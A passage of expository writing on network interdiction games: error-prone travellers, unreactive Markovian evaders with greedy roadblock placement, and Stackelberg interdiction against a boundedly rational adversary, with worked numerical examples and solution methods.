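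This attack backfires very easily because it gains only 0.01 against a perfect traveller, a gain that even rare mistakes outweigh. In Gutfraind and colleagues' general model, a traveller at a node picks the next arc with probability proportional to exp(−*λz*), where *z* is the length of the shortest path that begins with that arc. A large *λ* means few mistakes. In the example, the attack helps the traveller whenever *λ* is below about 3.9, and at that value the traveller takes the path of length 9 on fewer than 1 per cent of trips. An attack that added a full unit to the shortest path would be much less sensitive to mistakes.

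Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan, in *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders*, go further and assume that the evader doesn't respond to the attack. Their examples include bank robbers who don't know about the roadblocks and smugglers who pass hidden detectors. The order of moves then makes no difference, and the interdictor only has to find a best response to random movement with known probabilities. Finding it is NP-hard, as in Jain and colleagues' game. But adding one arc at a time, always the one that raises the capture probability most, achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result.

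Like Wilder's algorithm for checkpoints, the method relies on diminishing returns from extra roadblocks. Because an arc's benefit can only shrink from one step to the next, the algorithm can also skip re-evaluating any arc whose old benefit is already too low. On a test network with 110 arcs and ten attacks, it needed 33 evaluations instead of 991. If the evaders reacted, a roadblock could divert them towards another arc and make that arc more valuable, so neither the guarantee nor the shortcut would hold.

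Between these extremes is a traveller who responds to the interdictor's odds, but imperfectly. In Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, a defender protects nodes at random. The adversary knows the probability of protection at each node and takes path *τ* with probability proportional to

exp(*U*(*τ*)/*μ*)

where *U*(*τ*) is the adversary's total utility on the path, and *μ* measures how error-prone the adversary is. As *μ* approaches zero, the adversary always takes the best path. This game is sequential too, although the adversary sees only the odds and not the outcome of the draw.

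Mistakes of this kind don't always change the interdictor's best plan. On the two-route map, the expected lengths of the two roads add up to 28 whatever odds the interdictor announces, so a traveller who favours the shorter road averages at most 14. The interdictor can guarantee 14 by making the two expected lengths equal, so the equilibrium odds are best for every *μ*.

The result changes if the penalties differ. Suppose an attack adds 6 on the short road and 30 on the long one. At equilibrium, the interdictor attacks the short road 89 per cent of the time, and the value is 15.33. If the traveller errs with *μ* = 2, the interdictor should attack the short road only about 85 per cent of the time, because the long road is now the better target. Compared with the equilibrium strategy, this raises the average length by 0.23, but lowers it by 0.24 if the traveller actually makes no mistakes.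 Because the possible gain and loss are nearly equal, the interdictor needs good evidence about the traveller's behaviour before giving up the guarantee.

The defender's problem is also harder to solve. Mai and colleagues prove it NP-hard when the adversary makes no mistakes, and with mistakes it becomes non-convex, so an algorithm that improves a plan step by step can get stuck. One of their methods avoids listing the paths by working backwards from the destination. If *Z*(*s*) is the sum of exp(*U*/*μ*) over all paths from node *s*, and *v*(*s*) is the adversary's utility from visiting *s*, then

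*Z*(*s*) = exp(*v*(*s*)/*μ*) × Σ *Z*(*s*′), summed over the nodes *s*′ that follow *s*

Another method samples paths and replaces the exponential function with short straight segments, so that integer programming can find a nearly optimal plan.

In the 2024 conference version, Mai and colleagues tested both methods on random networks with 20 to 100 nodes. The sampling method found the best plan most often, in 45 to 65 per cent of cases depending on network size. All the methods compared assumed the same rule for the adversary's mistakes, and the utilities were random numbers, so the tests measure how well the methods optimise against that rule. Testing whether real smugglers or attackers choose paths this way would require data on their choices.
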